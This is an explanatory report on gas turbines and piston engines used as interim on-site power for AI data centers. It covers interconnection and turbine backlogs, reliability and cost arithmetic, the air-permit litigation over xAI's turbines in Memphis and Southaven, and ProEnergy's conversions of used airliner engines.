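# Small Gas Turbines and Reciprocating Engines as Interim On-Site Power for AI Data Centers

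## Why data centers turn to small gas turbines and engines

AI data centers house specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest campuses now under construction need a gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts) or more of electricity at all hours, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Most data centers buy power from a utility over the public grid. Since 2024, a growing number of developers have installed gas-fired generators on their own sites because a new grid connection takes years to get, as does the large turbine used in a conventional gas plant. They install machines that arrive sooner and are small by power industry standards: turbines adapted from jet engines, compact industrial turbines, and piston engines of the sort that drive ships. All of these burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour than the best modern gas plants, and few of their designers expected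 them to run day and night for years.

### Behind the meter, with or without the grid

Behind-the-meter power is electricity that a customer generates on its own side of the utility's meter, which sits where the customer's wires join the grid. The term applies whether or not the site also has a grid connection. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) sort these sites by what the connection can do. An off-grid site has no working connection. At a grid-parallel site, both the local plant and the grid can power the computers. An export-only site may sell surplus power to the grid but may not draw any from it. Its generators still stay synchronized with the grid, which helps steady their frequency.

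How well a "grid-parallel" data center can withstand losing its own generation depends on how much power it is allowed to import. Suppose a 1,000 MW data center has 1,200 MW of on-site generation. If it can import 1,000 MW from the grid, it can lose all of that generation and keep running. With a limit of 250 MW, it would immediately have to find another 750 MW of power or shut down that much load.

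A site can also change category over time. Bridge power is on-site generation meant to run a data center until its grid connection arrives. The generators can then stay on as backup, so the owner doesn't need a separate set of diesel generators. xAI did this with mobile turbines at its first Memphis data center. Other developers plan to use their own plant as the main supply and add the grid later as backup. Holbrook and colleagues describe projects expected to have 99 to 99.9% uptime off-grid and 99.9 to 99.99% once connected.

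### Two queues

Rabobank puts the wait for a grid connection at 36 to 84 months, compared with 12 to 24 months to build a data center. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 survey by the data company Cleanview, reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, which matches the top of Rabobank's range. In Texas, large customers' requests for grid connections rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW by November 2025.

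Much of that demand is speculative. Utilities must study how each large load would affect the network, and developers who fear a long queue file requests in several places at once, which makes the wait longer for everyone. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), an earlier SemiAnalysis report, gives the example of AEP Ohio, a utility that had 35 GW of requests by mid-2024, 68% of them from developers who had not secured any land. Developers who have a site and a tenant must still wait behind these requests.

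Building a conventional power plant means waiting in a different queue. These plants use frame turbines, which are large, heavy machines of up to roughly 400 MW each. Owners usually run them in combined cycle, where the exhaust heat makes steam to drive a second turbine. A turbine that runs alone, in simple cycle, wastes that heat.

In April 2026, the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported in *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* that global orders stood at 110 GW at the end of 2025, while manufacturers could build 60 to 70 GW a year. The 110 GW is probably one year's orders rather than the whole backlog, since the largest manufacturer, GE Vernova, had a backlog of almost that much by itself. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports that GE Vernova's backlog grew from 100 to 116 GW in the second quarter of 2026 and that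 the company was by then taking reservations for delivery in 2031. By November it expected to end the year with at least 130 GW under contract, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

The other two big manufacturers are not much quicker. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) quotes an executive who puts delivery at five years. Siemens Energy had somewhat more room in June. S&P Global reported that it had sold out until fiscal 2028 and that slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. Wood Mackenzie puts lead times at six years. Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, told Utility Dive that a large turbine would take about five years and a small one 18 to 36 months.

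Size explains part of that difference. Only a few plants in the world can forge the largest turbine parts, Noble says, and smaller machines do not need those parts. But small and large turbines both need blades for their hottest section that a handful of suppliers cast as single crystals of nickel alloy. Piston engines mostly avoid this bottleneck. Pandey and colleagues note that they run at 600 to 700°C, so most of the engine can be made of cast iron, steel and aluminum.

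### The machines compared

Buyers choose among four kinds of smaller machine. An aeroderivative turbine is an aircraft engine adapted to drive a generator. An industrial turbine works on the same principle but is designed for use on the ground, with lower operating temperatures and simpler parts. The other two are reciprocating (piston) engines, one high-speed (1,500 to 1,800 revolutions per minute) and one medium-speed (500 to 1,000).

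Heat rate is the fuel energy a machine burns to generate one kilowatt-hour of electricity, so lower is better. One kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 British thermal units (Btu), so a machine that is 40% efficient has a heat rate of about 8,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour.

| Machine | Unit size | Delivery | Cold start to full output | Heat rate (Btu/kWh) | Installed cost per kW | Overhaul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
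| Frame turbine, combined cycle | up to about 400 MW per gas turbine | 5–6 years, plus about 2 to build | 30 minutes or more | under 5,700 | $2,000–3,000 | long planned outages |
| Aeroderivative, simple cycle | about 30–115 MW | 18–36 months | 5–10 minutes | 8,100–9,000 (vendor's claim) | $1,700–2,000 | replacement core |
| Industrial turbine, simple cycle | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | about 20 minutes | generally above aeroderivatives | $1,500–1,800 | replacement core |
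| High-speed engine | 0.5–4.5 MW | 15–24 months | within 10 minutes | roughly 7,700 | $1,700–2,000 | 20,000 hours (top end), 60,000–80,000 (major); makers' figures |
| Medium-speed engine | 5–20 MW | 15–24 months | within 10 minutes | roughly 7,700 | $1,700–2,000 | less wear at lower speed |

The delivery times, start times and costs of the smaller machines come mainly from Pandey and colleagues (December 2025). Prices have risen and queues have lengthened since then. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues found that the first open slots for turbines were after 2030, and data center orders had shifted toward engines. Buyers who need power sooner can still pay a premium for a used turbine or for another buyer's place in the queue.

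The aeroderivative heat rate is a vendor's claim. In *AI DATA CENTERS TIME TO POWER*, a GE Vernova white paper, Chaaban, Hart and De Simone give efficiencies of 38 to 42% and a cold start in as little as five minutes for certain models. Thomas reports that Caterpillar's engines go from zero to full load in about seven seconds, presumably when the operator keeps them warm. The engine heat rate is an estimate from a single contract. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that 150 million cubic feet of gas a day would run about 750 MW of engines at the Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas, which is roughly 7,700 Btu per kilowatt-hour on the same basis as the other figures.

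The "turbine price" quoted for a frame plant can mean the cost of the turbine alone or of the complete plant. Wood Mackenzie expects the turbine alone to reach $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027 and says it makes up 20 to 30% of the cost of a combined-cycle project, so the whole project would cost $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt. According to EPRI research reported in Utility Dive, average "gas turbine prices" rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 within six months, which only makes sense as the cost of a complete plant.

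Small machines are not clearly more expensive to buy. Their drawbacks are in fuel and maintenance, but fast installation makes up for a lot. Crews can install an aeroderivative turbine in two to four weeks, compared with about two years for a large combined-cycle plant. Medium-speed engines take longer because they are heavy, and their installation and testing can take ten months. Pandey and colleagues observe that orders tend to go to whichever supplier has open production slots and a credible delivery date, almost regardless of the other specifications. Meta's Socrates South plant in Ohio, for instance, combines three models of industrial turbine with a set of Caterpillar engines.

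### How many spares a site needs

All generators stop sometimes, and an off-grid site can't draw on the grid when one does. Pandey and colleagues estimate that the US grid delivers power about 99.93% of the time, or all but about six hours a year. To match that, an off-grid site needs spare generators, and the number depends heavily on their size.

Take a data center that needs 200 MW. Assume that each generator is available 95% of the time and that failures are independent, meaning that one breakdown makes another neither more nor less likely. If the plant has *n* units and can spare *s* of them, the chance that it can carry the load is the chance that no more than *s* are out at once:

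P = Σ (from k = 0 to s) C(n, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(n−k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* broken units out of *n*.

Four 48 MW turbines supply only 192 MW, so five must run to carry the load. A plant of seven has two spares and a nameplate capacity (the maximum output on paper) of 336 MW. It carries the load 99.6% of the time and falls short for about 33 hours a year. With 4.25 MW engines, 48 must run. A plant of 56 has eight spares and a nameplate capacity of 238 MW, yet it carries the load 99.8% of the time and falls short for about 15 hours a year. Neither plant is as reliable as the grid. Another turbine would raise the first plant's figure to 99.96% but add 48 MW of capacity, while another engine would raise the second's to 99.95% and add only 4.25 MW.

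The drawback of using many small units is frequent maintenance. If each engine needs a minor service every 2,000 running hours, a plant that keeps 48 engines running needs about 210 services a year, or four a week.

The comparison is also sensitive to the assumed availability. S&P Global (2026) gives common estimates for combined-cycle plants of 2% unscheduled outage and 7% scheduled maintenance, which together leave 91% availability. At 91%, the order reverses, and the seven turbines carry the load 98.1% of the time while the 56 engines carry it only 93.9% of the time, because the engine plant has so little spare capacity. This calculation is too pessimistic for a well-run site, whose managers can stagger maintenance and avoid the hottest weeks, and the estimates are for a different kind of plant. Still, a developer who buys few spare engines depends on good availability.

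One vendor team, Chaaban and colleagues, claims that aeroderivatives may need as little as 5 to 10% extra capacity to reach 99.999% availability. Under the formula above, a margin of about 10% is enough for a 2,000 MW site with 30 MW turbines that are each available 99% of the time. The same margin falls far short for a 200 MW site with units available 95% of the time.

The assumption that engines fail independently is a bigger problem. The formula gives a very low probability of many engines failing at once because it multiplies many small probabilities together, but all 56 engines may draw gas from one pipeline. If the gas supply fails for one day each year, the engine plant's expected shortfall rises from 15 hours to about 39, and a hundred more engines would not remove any of the added 24. Hot weather also cuts the output of every turbine on the site at the same time. Holbrook and colleagues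 list remedies for a gas failure, including a second pipeline feed, stored liquefied gas and machines that can burn a second fuel. Each adds a cost that a count of spare generators leaves out.

Some early projects avoided part of this expense because their computers were training models. A training run can resume from saved progress after an interruption, but a customer waiting for a model's answer loses the service. Pandey and colleagues say that xAI and the developer Crusoe could therefore do without much of the usual redundancy while they waited for grid power.

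### What a delay costs

Small turbines running in simple cycle use more fuel than combined-cycle plants. Suppose one plant of each type supplies a steady 1 GW for a year, with the simple-cycle plant at 40% efficiency and the combined-cycle plant at 60%. The simple-cycle plant burns about 2,800 Btu more per kilowatt-hour, or about 3,150 Btu by higher heating value, the measure used in gas sales. Over the year's 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, it uses about 27.6 million more million-Btu units of gas. At an assumed price of $4 per million Btu, that adds about $110 million to the annual fuel bill.

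The plant itself is the larger cost. Holbrook and colleagues estimate it at about $5 billion for an off-grid site with 1 GW of computing equipment. That is well above the cost of 1 GW of generators in the table, because the plant must also power the cooling and needs spares, switchgear and often batteries.

These costs must be weighed against the revenue from opening sooner, for which two widely quoted estimates differ by a factor of almost ten. Cleanview uses $10–12 billion per GW a year, which is rent for computers. Thomas illustrates this range with a September 2025 contract in which Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing, or $11.6 million per MW a year. SemiAnalysis used the same range in 2025, but Holbrook and colleagues now write that the sale of model output to an AI company's customers can bring in $100 billion per GW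 a year. Adding the two estimates would count the same money twice, since an AI company may pay the rent out of those sales.

On the rental figure, 1 GW earns about $30 million a day. The extra fuel for a year costs less than four days of revenue, and revenue from five or six months of earlier operation equals the plant's cost. On the SemiAnalysis figure, revenue equals the plant's cost in under three weeks.

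Neither figure is profit. The rent has to cover the chips, the building and the electricity, and Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the data center alone, including its on-site power plant, costs more than $20 billion per GW in many cases. They also report gross margins above 90% on sales of model output, but gross margin normally excludes the cost of the research and training that produced the model. The $100 billion figure also assumes that the whole gigawatt serves paying customers at current prices, but a cluster that trains new models produces no direct revenue.

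Part of the revenue lost to a delay is only postponed, because a five-year contract that starts a year late still runs for five years. If the owner has already bought the chips, they age in a warehouse and their rental value falls. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described that risk in November 2025, when the company was short of powered buildings for its chips. The loss is smaller if the owner can delay buying the chips too. Even so, a developer who recovered only a quarter of the rental revenue from a one-year head start would gain $2.5–3 billion, which is far more than the extra fuel costs but less than the full price of the plant.

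Once a data center is open, on-site power usually costs more than grid power. Rabobank estimates $100–165 per megawatt-hour for behind-the-meter power and $90–95 for grid power. A combined-cycle plant in Texas can produce electricity for $61 per megawatt-hour, according to S&P Global, but a data center that relied on that plant alone would be without power for 788 hours a year at the outage rates above. Pandey and colleagues attribute the higher cost of on-site power mainly to redundancy.

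For a steady 1 GW, Rabobank's range implies a premium of about $45 million to $650 million a year. Rabobank also estimates that power makes up only 10 to 15% of a data center's total cost of ownership, which helps explain why buyers tolerate even the upper end. But buyers pay the premium every year that the machines remain the main supply, in return for a one-time head start.

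## xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven, and the dispute over their permits

On-site generators give a developer a head start only if regulators let them run. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which SpaceX now owns, installed gas turbines without air permits in Memphis, Tennessee, and then just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Regulators in both places held that temporary turbines did not need permits. In October 2026, a federal judge rejected the reasoning behind the Mississippi exemption.

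### Colossus 1 in Memphis

The Memphis chamber of commerce announced xAI's first data center in the city, later named Colossus 1, in June 2024. xAI began installing turbines shortly afterwards, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The center represents residents' groups and the civil rights organization NAACP against xAI, so its timeline is one side's account. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), from a later lawsuit over Southaven, puts the Memphis fleet at 16 turbines (about 105 MW) in August 2024 and 35 turbines (421 MW) by the end of March 2025.

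xAI applied in January 2025 for a permit to run 15 turbines. In April, SELC's aerial photographs showed 35 on the site. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 of them were running, but thermal images from later that month showed more than 30 in operation.

On July 2, 2025, the Shelby County Health Department approved the permit for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 MW. They are Solar Turbines units such as the SMT-130, a trailer-mounted version of the company's Titan 130. These are industrial turbines, though news reports sometimes group them with converted jet engines.

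Once Colossus 1 had grid power, the permitted units remained as backup. SELC reports that xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after the NAACP gave notice in June 2025 that it intended to sue.

SELC's clients appealed both the permit and the county's policy of letting temporary turbines run without one. After a seven-hour hearing in December 2025, the local air pollution control board dismissed the appeals as moot, meaning it saw no dispute left to decide. The Daily Memphian's *While board finds xAI’s air emissions permit valid, they were skeptical* (2025) reported that the permit would stand but that a policy change might follow. The board's decision did not settle whether the original 35 turbines had needed permits.

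### Power swings and batteries

The chips at Colossus 1 were also a difficult load for small generators. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results. Power demand drops at each pause and jumps when the calculation resumes. At Colossus 1, demand swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which is 10 to 19% of the 105 MW of turbine capacity on the site in August 2024.

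A turbine's fuel controls are too slow to follow changes like that. When the load jumps, the generator immediately becomes harder to turn, but the turbine keeps driving it with the same force, so the shaft between them twists and springs back. At three swings a second, the shaft twists about 260,000 times a day. Metal that easily survives one such twist can crack from fatigue after many millions. It can crack sooner if the swings come close to the shaft's natural rate of vibration, because each twist then adds to the last.

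xAI installed Tesla Megapack batteries to absorb the swings. Their electronics can switch between charging and discharging within milliseconds, so the batteries take in power when the chips pause and return it when they resume. The generators then supply a nearly steady average. The job takes very little stored energy: 20 MW for a quarter of a second is 5 megajoules, or about 1.4 kilowatt-hours. The batteries need a high power rating and a fast response far more than they need storage.

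### When a gas plant needs an air permit

US law classifies new plants by their potential to emit, which is the amount of a pollutant a plant would release if it ran at full output all year, unless an enforceable limit lowers it. For gas turbines, the main concern is usually NOx (nitrogen oxides), which forms smog. In an area that officially meets federal air standards, a turbine plant with the potential to emit 250 tons or more of NOx a year is a "major source". Its owner must get a permit before construction, show by modeling that the plant will not cause pollution to exceed those standards, and install the best available pollution controls.

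Suppose a 250 MW plant emits 0.10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour:

250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g/kWh = 219 million g = 219 metric tons, or about 241 US tons

That plant is just under the threshold. A 500 MW plant would have to emit about half as much per kilowatt-hour to stay under it. Operators usually do this with selective catalytic reduction, which adds ammonia or urea to the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst that removes most of the NOx. The reduction lowers a plant's potential to emit only if a permit or another enforceable rule requires the owner to keep the equipment running.

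Mississippi's federally approved air plan requires a construction permit even for stationary sources that stay under 250 tons, unless they qualify for a listed exemption, such as the one for mobile sources.

Federal law has a similar category, the "nonroad engine", which covers movable equipment such as construction machinery. Regulators control these engines mainly through standards for their manufacturers, so a site needs no air permit to run them. A portable generator can qualify, but it loses that status if it stays in one place for more than 12 months. An engine is also excluded if it is subject to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) performance standards for stationary sources.

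The NAACP relies on that last exclusion. EPA's existing standard for stationary turbines covers any turbine, except the smallest, that does not propel itself while working, and under its definition such a turbine may be "mounted on a vehicle for portability." On this reading, a turbine on a trailer is stationary from its first day, and the 12-month limit does not apply.

EPA revised its turbine standards in January 2026 and put turbines that stay at a site for 24 months or less in a separate category with its own NOx limit. That category would make little sense if temporary turbines were not stationary sources. SELC says the revision states outright that portable and temporary turbines require permits. The duty to hold a permit comes from other parts of the Clean Air Act and from state plans, not from performance standards, which limit emissions. But the rule weakens the argument that a turbine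 is exempt from permitting because it is on a trailer or stays only briefly.

### The move to Southaven

In July 2025, xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech bought a former power plant site in Southaven, about a mile from xAI's second Memphis data center, Colossus 2. On July 25, an xAI vice president told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) that the company believed it could run turbines there without permits. MDEQ agreed four days later, provided that each turbine stayed on a portable unit, such as a flatbed trailer, and left the site within 12 months. The first three turbines arrived on August 1.

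Published counts of the turbines differ mainly because the fleet kept growing. Aerial photographs showed 18 on October 31, 2025, and 27 by January 3, 2026. SELC says xAI added six more in March. Court filings listed 57 by June, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The environmental law group Earthjustice, which also represents the NAACP, counted 59 in *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI*. The number peaked at 69, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*.

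Of the first 27 turbines, 14 were SMT-130s and 12 were TM2500s, which are converted aircraft engines. The NAACP says xAI fitted selective catalytic reduction only to the SMT-130s. The others had water injection, which lowers NOx by cooling the flame but is much less effective than catalytic reduction.

Meanwhile, xAI applied to build a permanent plant on the same site. On March 10, 2026, the state permit board unanimously approved 41 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW. The permit does not cover the temporary turbines, which are different models. A week earlier, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, had promised President Trump that xAI would develop 1.2 GW as the supercomputer's "primary source" of power, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*.

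The NOx figures for these plants come from permits and the plaintiffs. The last column divides each yearly total by the electricity the plant would generate in a year at full output.

| Plant | Capacity | NOx, US tons a year | Basis | NOx per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, 15 permitted turbines | 247 MW | 87 | permit limit | 0.036 g |
| Southaven, first 27 temporary turbines | 495 MW | about 1,700 | plaintiffs' estimate of potential | 0.36 g |
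| Southaven, 41 permanent turbines | 1,200 MW | 423 | permit limit | 0.037 g |

The two permits allow almost the same emission rate, and the alleged rate for the temporary turbines is about ten times higher. At the permitted rate, the 27 temporary turbines would have emitted about 175 tons a year, well below the major-source threshold. If the plaintiffs' estimate is right, xAI could probably have avoided the strictest kind of permit by fitting better controls to every turbine and accepting an enforceable limit. It would still have needed an ordinary state permit, and fitting the controls takes time.

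None of the three totals is a measurement. The 1,700-ton figure is based on full output all year, and actual emissions would be lower if some turbines stood idle. The plaintiffs' figure has since risen as the fleet has grown, and they now allege more than 5,000 tons of NOx a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

### Evidence on air quality and health

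Evidence about the air people have breathed near the turbines is limited. SELC cites a study, covered by TIME in August 2025, that used NASA data and found 3% more nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived in Memphis, with peaks in late 2024. SELC does not say who paid for the study. Nitrogen dioxide also comes from traffic and other industry, and its concentration changes with the weather, so a 3% rise is by itself weak evidence that the turbines were the cause.

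In February 2026, SELC released a second study, which it presumably paid for. The consultancy Empower Analytics estimated the fine particle pollution from the more than 40 turbines that xAI planned for Southaven and put the health damage at tens of millions of dollars. That forecast is for the permanent plant, so it is of little use in assessing the temporary turbines that the NAACP is suing over.

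xAI has evidence of its own. In an October 2026 court brief summarized by Bot Mutiny, it cites monitoring data and expert modeling that it says show the temporary turbines have not caused violations of air standards and will not do so. It adds that the area is officially in compliance for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. The NAACP agrees about the official status but says that monitors in both DeSoto County, where Southaven lies, and Memphis have recorded ozone above the federal limit for several years. Both statements can be true, because an official designation does not change automatically when readings do.

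The NAACP argues that Mississippi's own rules required xAI to offset the permanent plant's emissions with cuts at other polluters nearby, because the area's smog exceeds the standard regardless of its designation. The permit does not require these offsets.

Residents complain about noise as well as emissions. One NAACP member, a nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines, wears earplugs to sleep at night. Hundreds of people attended a February 2026 hearing on the permanent plant, and SELC says that nobody spoke in favor of the plant.

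### *NAACP v. X.AI Corp.*

The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court on April 14, 2026, under the Clean Air Act's citizen-suit provision, which lets private citizens sue when regulators do not. The plaintiffs claim that the companies built and ran a stationary source without a state permit, and that they built a major source without the stricter permit and controls. They also claim that the turbines could emit about 19 tons of formaldehyde a year, above the 10-ton threshold for a major source of that pollutant. In May, they asked for a preliminary injunction to shut the turbines down while the case continues.

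xAI answers that the turbines are mobile and temporary. It also points out that it had written approval from the state, which it obtained before the first turbine arrived. This is probably its most sympathetic argument, since a company can hardly do more than ask the responsible agency. MDEQ still maintains that the turbines comply with state rules, and Hardiman, in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines*, reports the state's view that the lawsuit threatens its ability to regulate its own environment. The plaintiffs reply that a state agency cannot waive a federal requirement. They also dispute the word "mobile": each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, and xAI set them on concrete pads.

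The claim that the turbines are temporary has since weakened. The first machines reached their 12-month limit in August 2026, before the permanent plant was ready. Lin (2026) reports in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* that MDEQ let some of them run for five more months. xAI also agreed with the state to remove all 69, which the investor site Webull reports will take until July 2027. By then the site will have relied on temporary turbines for almost two years, even if most machines stayed for little more than one.

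On June 15, 2026, the Justice Department sided with xAI. In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, it asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then have it dismissed. The department argued that enforcing federal law, including deciding not to enforce it, is the executive branch's job, and it also cited national security. Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief AI officer, declared that xAI's Grok model had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the war with Iran, and warned that limits on energy supply could impair the military's future use of such tools. A lawyer for Earthjustice called the intervention "a desperate attempt to protect wealthy tech companies."

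Chief District Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the case but could not end it. She found the national-security argument irrelevant to the motion to dismiss. Under the Clean Air Act, officials can block a citizen suit through enforcement only by bringing their own case and pursuing it diligently, and EPA has not brought one (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). Four days after the ruling, the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP in the same lawsuit, asking the court to declare that the case cannot proceed over the government's objection.

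On October 30, Brown also denied xAI's request to dismiss the suit. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air plan and that citizen suits do not usurp the president's powers, because the plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that Brown accepted that MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but said the court was not bound by that position. The ruling removes the exemption on which the company and the state had mainly relied, but it does not find xAI liable.

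If xAI loses, the law allows a penalty of up to $124,426 per day for each violation. For a single violation running from August 1, 2025, to the date of that ruling, the maximum would be about $57 million. At the estimated rental rate of $30 million a day per GW, 400 MW of computing earns that much in about five days. A court that treated each turbine as a separate violation could impose more than $1 billion, but judges have discretion and rarely need to impose the maximum. An injunction is a more serious threat to xAI, which says that without the turbines Grok "would effectively cease to function" and the company would lose billions of dollars.

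The court postponed an injunction hearing planned for August 24. The injunction request was probably still undecided as of November 22, when the latest case update on Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* was the October 30 ruling. The national-security argument may matter more for the injunction than it did for the motion to dismiss, because a judge deciding on an injunction must consider the public interest.

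The permanent plant has kept its permit so far. Ireland's *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (2026) reports that the state board upheld its approval of the 41 turbines after a hearing on November 9 and 10. That same month, state regulators separately moved to penalize the company for starting construction in Southaven without water permits. Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026) reports that the company expected a fine of up to $6.1 million.

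xAI had removed 11 of the temporary turbines by the end of August. If the rest leave on schedule, an injunction will matter less with each month that passes, and the question could become moot as it did in Memphis. The claim for penalties would probably survive, since it concerns days on which the turbines have already run.

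## Turbines made from jet engines: ProEnergy and Boom Supersonic

Most aeroderivative turbines are new machines whose designs are adapted from engines that have already flown on aircraft. GE Vernova's TM2500, one of the models xAI used at Southaven, is an example. ProEnergy, a Missouri company, instead overhauls used airliner engines and turns them into generators. Boom Supersonic, a Denver startup that wants to build a supersonic airliner, is making a turbine for generating electricity from an engine that has never flown.

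### From aircraft engine to generator

In the core of a jet engine, a compressor squeezes the incoming air, a combustor burns fuel in it, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor. The gas leaving the core still carries a lot of energy. On an airliner, a second turbine uses that energy to turn the large fan at the front, which produces most of the thrust.

A power plant doesn't need thrust, so a company converting a jet engine removes the fan and uses the energy that would have driven it to turn a generator. In GE Vernova's LM6000, the shaft that would have turned the fan drives the generator directly. Boom's turbine drives the generator with a separate "free" power turbine on its own shaft. A two-pole generator must turn at 3,600 revolutions per minute to produce 60-hertz power, and the separate shaft lets the generator hold that speed while the engine's core speeds up and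 slows down with the load.

The inner part of the fan also starts compressing the air before it reaches the core. Boom removes the fan and replaces this lost compression with two extra compressor stages, according to *AI Needs More Power Than the Grid Can Deliver*, by the company's founder, Scholl. The six-stage high-pressure compressor and the single-stage turbine behind the combustor are the same as in the aircraft engine.

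The fuel system must also change because jet fuel enters the combustor as a liquid spray, while natural gas needs different nozzles. The gas must also arrive at a higher pressure than the air inside the combustor, so some sites need a fuel compressor. Radar Digital's *Retired aircraft engines generate power for AI data centers* (2026) reports that conversion also involves modifying the combustor.

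ProEnergy sells its turbines in blocks of two, packaged with ordinary power plant equipment: generators, electrical systems, coolers for the incoming air and selective catalytic reduction to remove NOx. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jet engine shortages threaten AI data center expansion*, a trailer-mounted set can be running within 30 days of reaching the site.

### ProEnergy's overhauled airliner engines

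ProEnergy makes the PE6000 by overhauling the core of a General Electric CF6-80C2, an engine used on Boeing 747s and 767s, and adding newly made parts for power generation. The turbine produces 48 MW and reaches full operation in about five minutes. Himmelstein (2026) reports in *Aircraft engines to power data centers* that the company has built 75 of them since 2020, including 21 for two data center projects, which total just over 1 GW. ProEnergy expected both projects to run the turbines for five to seven years, until their grid connections arrived.

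Five to seven years of nearly continuous running is 44,000 to 61,000 hours. Pope (2026), in *Retired jet engines find a second life powering AI data centers*, mentions that one ProEnergy turbine had run for 750 hours, or about a month, at a Houston plant by 2023. The figure is old and covers a single machine. The LM6000, whose design comes from the same aircraft engine, has a far longer record in power plants, which is probably the better reason to expect a PE6000 to last.

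ProEnergy says that when an engine needs maintenance, a crew can replace it with a spare within 72 hours. One swap a year would keep a turbine out of service only 0.8% of the time. But a spare has to be available, and data centers and airlines now compete for the same engines.

ProEnergy's standard package includes catalytic emissions equipment, so it should run much cleaner than the TM2500s at Southaven, which the NAACP says lacked such equipment.

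### The eight converted engines at Southaven

On November 3, 2026, the *New York Times* reported, based on state permits and satellite images, that xAI had installed eight ProEnergy turbines in Southaven. The temporary turbines there have no air permits, so these eight must belong to the permanent 41-turbine plant. At 48 MW each, they would supply 384 MW, almost a third of that plant's capacity.

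The state permit lets the converted engines emit carbon monoxide at twice the rate it sets for the other turbines, and volatile organic compounds at a rate 25% higher. Both pollutants come from fuel that has not burned completely. A cooler flame produces less NOx but more of both, so the higher limits may partly reflect how ProEnergy controls NOx. Radar Digital points out that these are limits, not measurements. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* reports that the Southern Environmental Law Center has challenged the state's approval of the turbines.

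Neither outlet gives the units of these limits, and the comparison depends on them. The other 33 turbines average about 25 MW, roughly half the size of a PE6000. If the limits are in pounds per hour, a PE6000 with twice the limit may emit no more carbon monoxide per kilowatt-hour than the smaller turbines. If they are concentrations, the permit allows the converted engines to emit exhaust with a higher concentration of carbon monoxide.

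### Crusoe's Goodnight campus

Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's first Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, plans to use ProEnergy turbines at another Texas site, the Goodnight campus, which it is developing for Google. Thomas describes the planned 933 MW plant in one passage as having 20 LM6000 turbines from GE Vernova, and in another, based on permits, as having 13 turbines from ProEnergy and seven from Dynamis Power Solutions. Both descriptions can be correct if all 20 turbines use GE's engine design and ProEnergy and Dynamis packaged them. ProEnergy would then supply 13 turbines, or a little over 600 MW.

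Whether these 13 engines have flown is less certain. Thomas says they once powered Boeing 747s. Bot Mutiny's *AI Data Centers Are Buying Used Gas Turbines and Jet-Derived Units* (2026), a summary of a Reuters investigation, notes that Reuters calls them only "based on" GE's jet engines. Thomas is probably right, since ProEnergy usually builds its turbines from used cores.

The 21 turbines that ProEnergy had sold to two data center projects may be the eight at Southaven and the 13 at Goodnight. But Himmelstein reported the 21 sales in February 2026, and Crusoe ordered its 13 turbines in April. If Crusoe's order is additional, ProEnergy has sold at least 34 turbines to data centers, with a total capacity of about 1.6 GW.

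We can't tell from either figure when the Goodnight turbines will run. Thomas listed the campus among projects that could get power in 2027 but had uncertain construction dates. At the time, Google had confirmed the partnership but had not publicly committed to buying the gas plant's output.

### How many old engines are there?

The largest estimate comes from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which estimated that engines on retired military aircraft in the Boneyard at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona could provide up to 40 GW. This is closer to a count of engines than a forecast of supply, because the engines have been out of service for more than a decade on average and nobody has established their condition. The military may also want to keep some, and each model would need its own conversion design.

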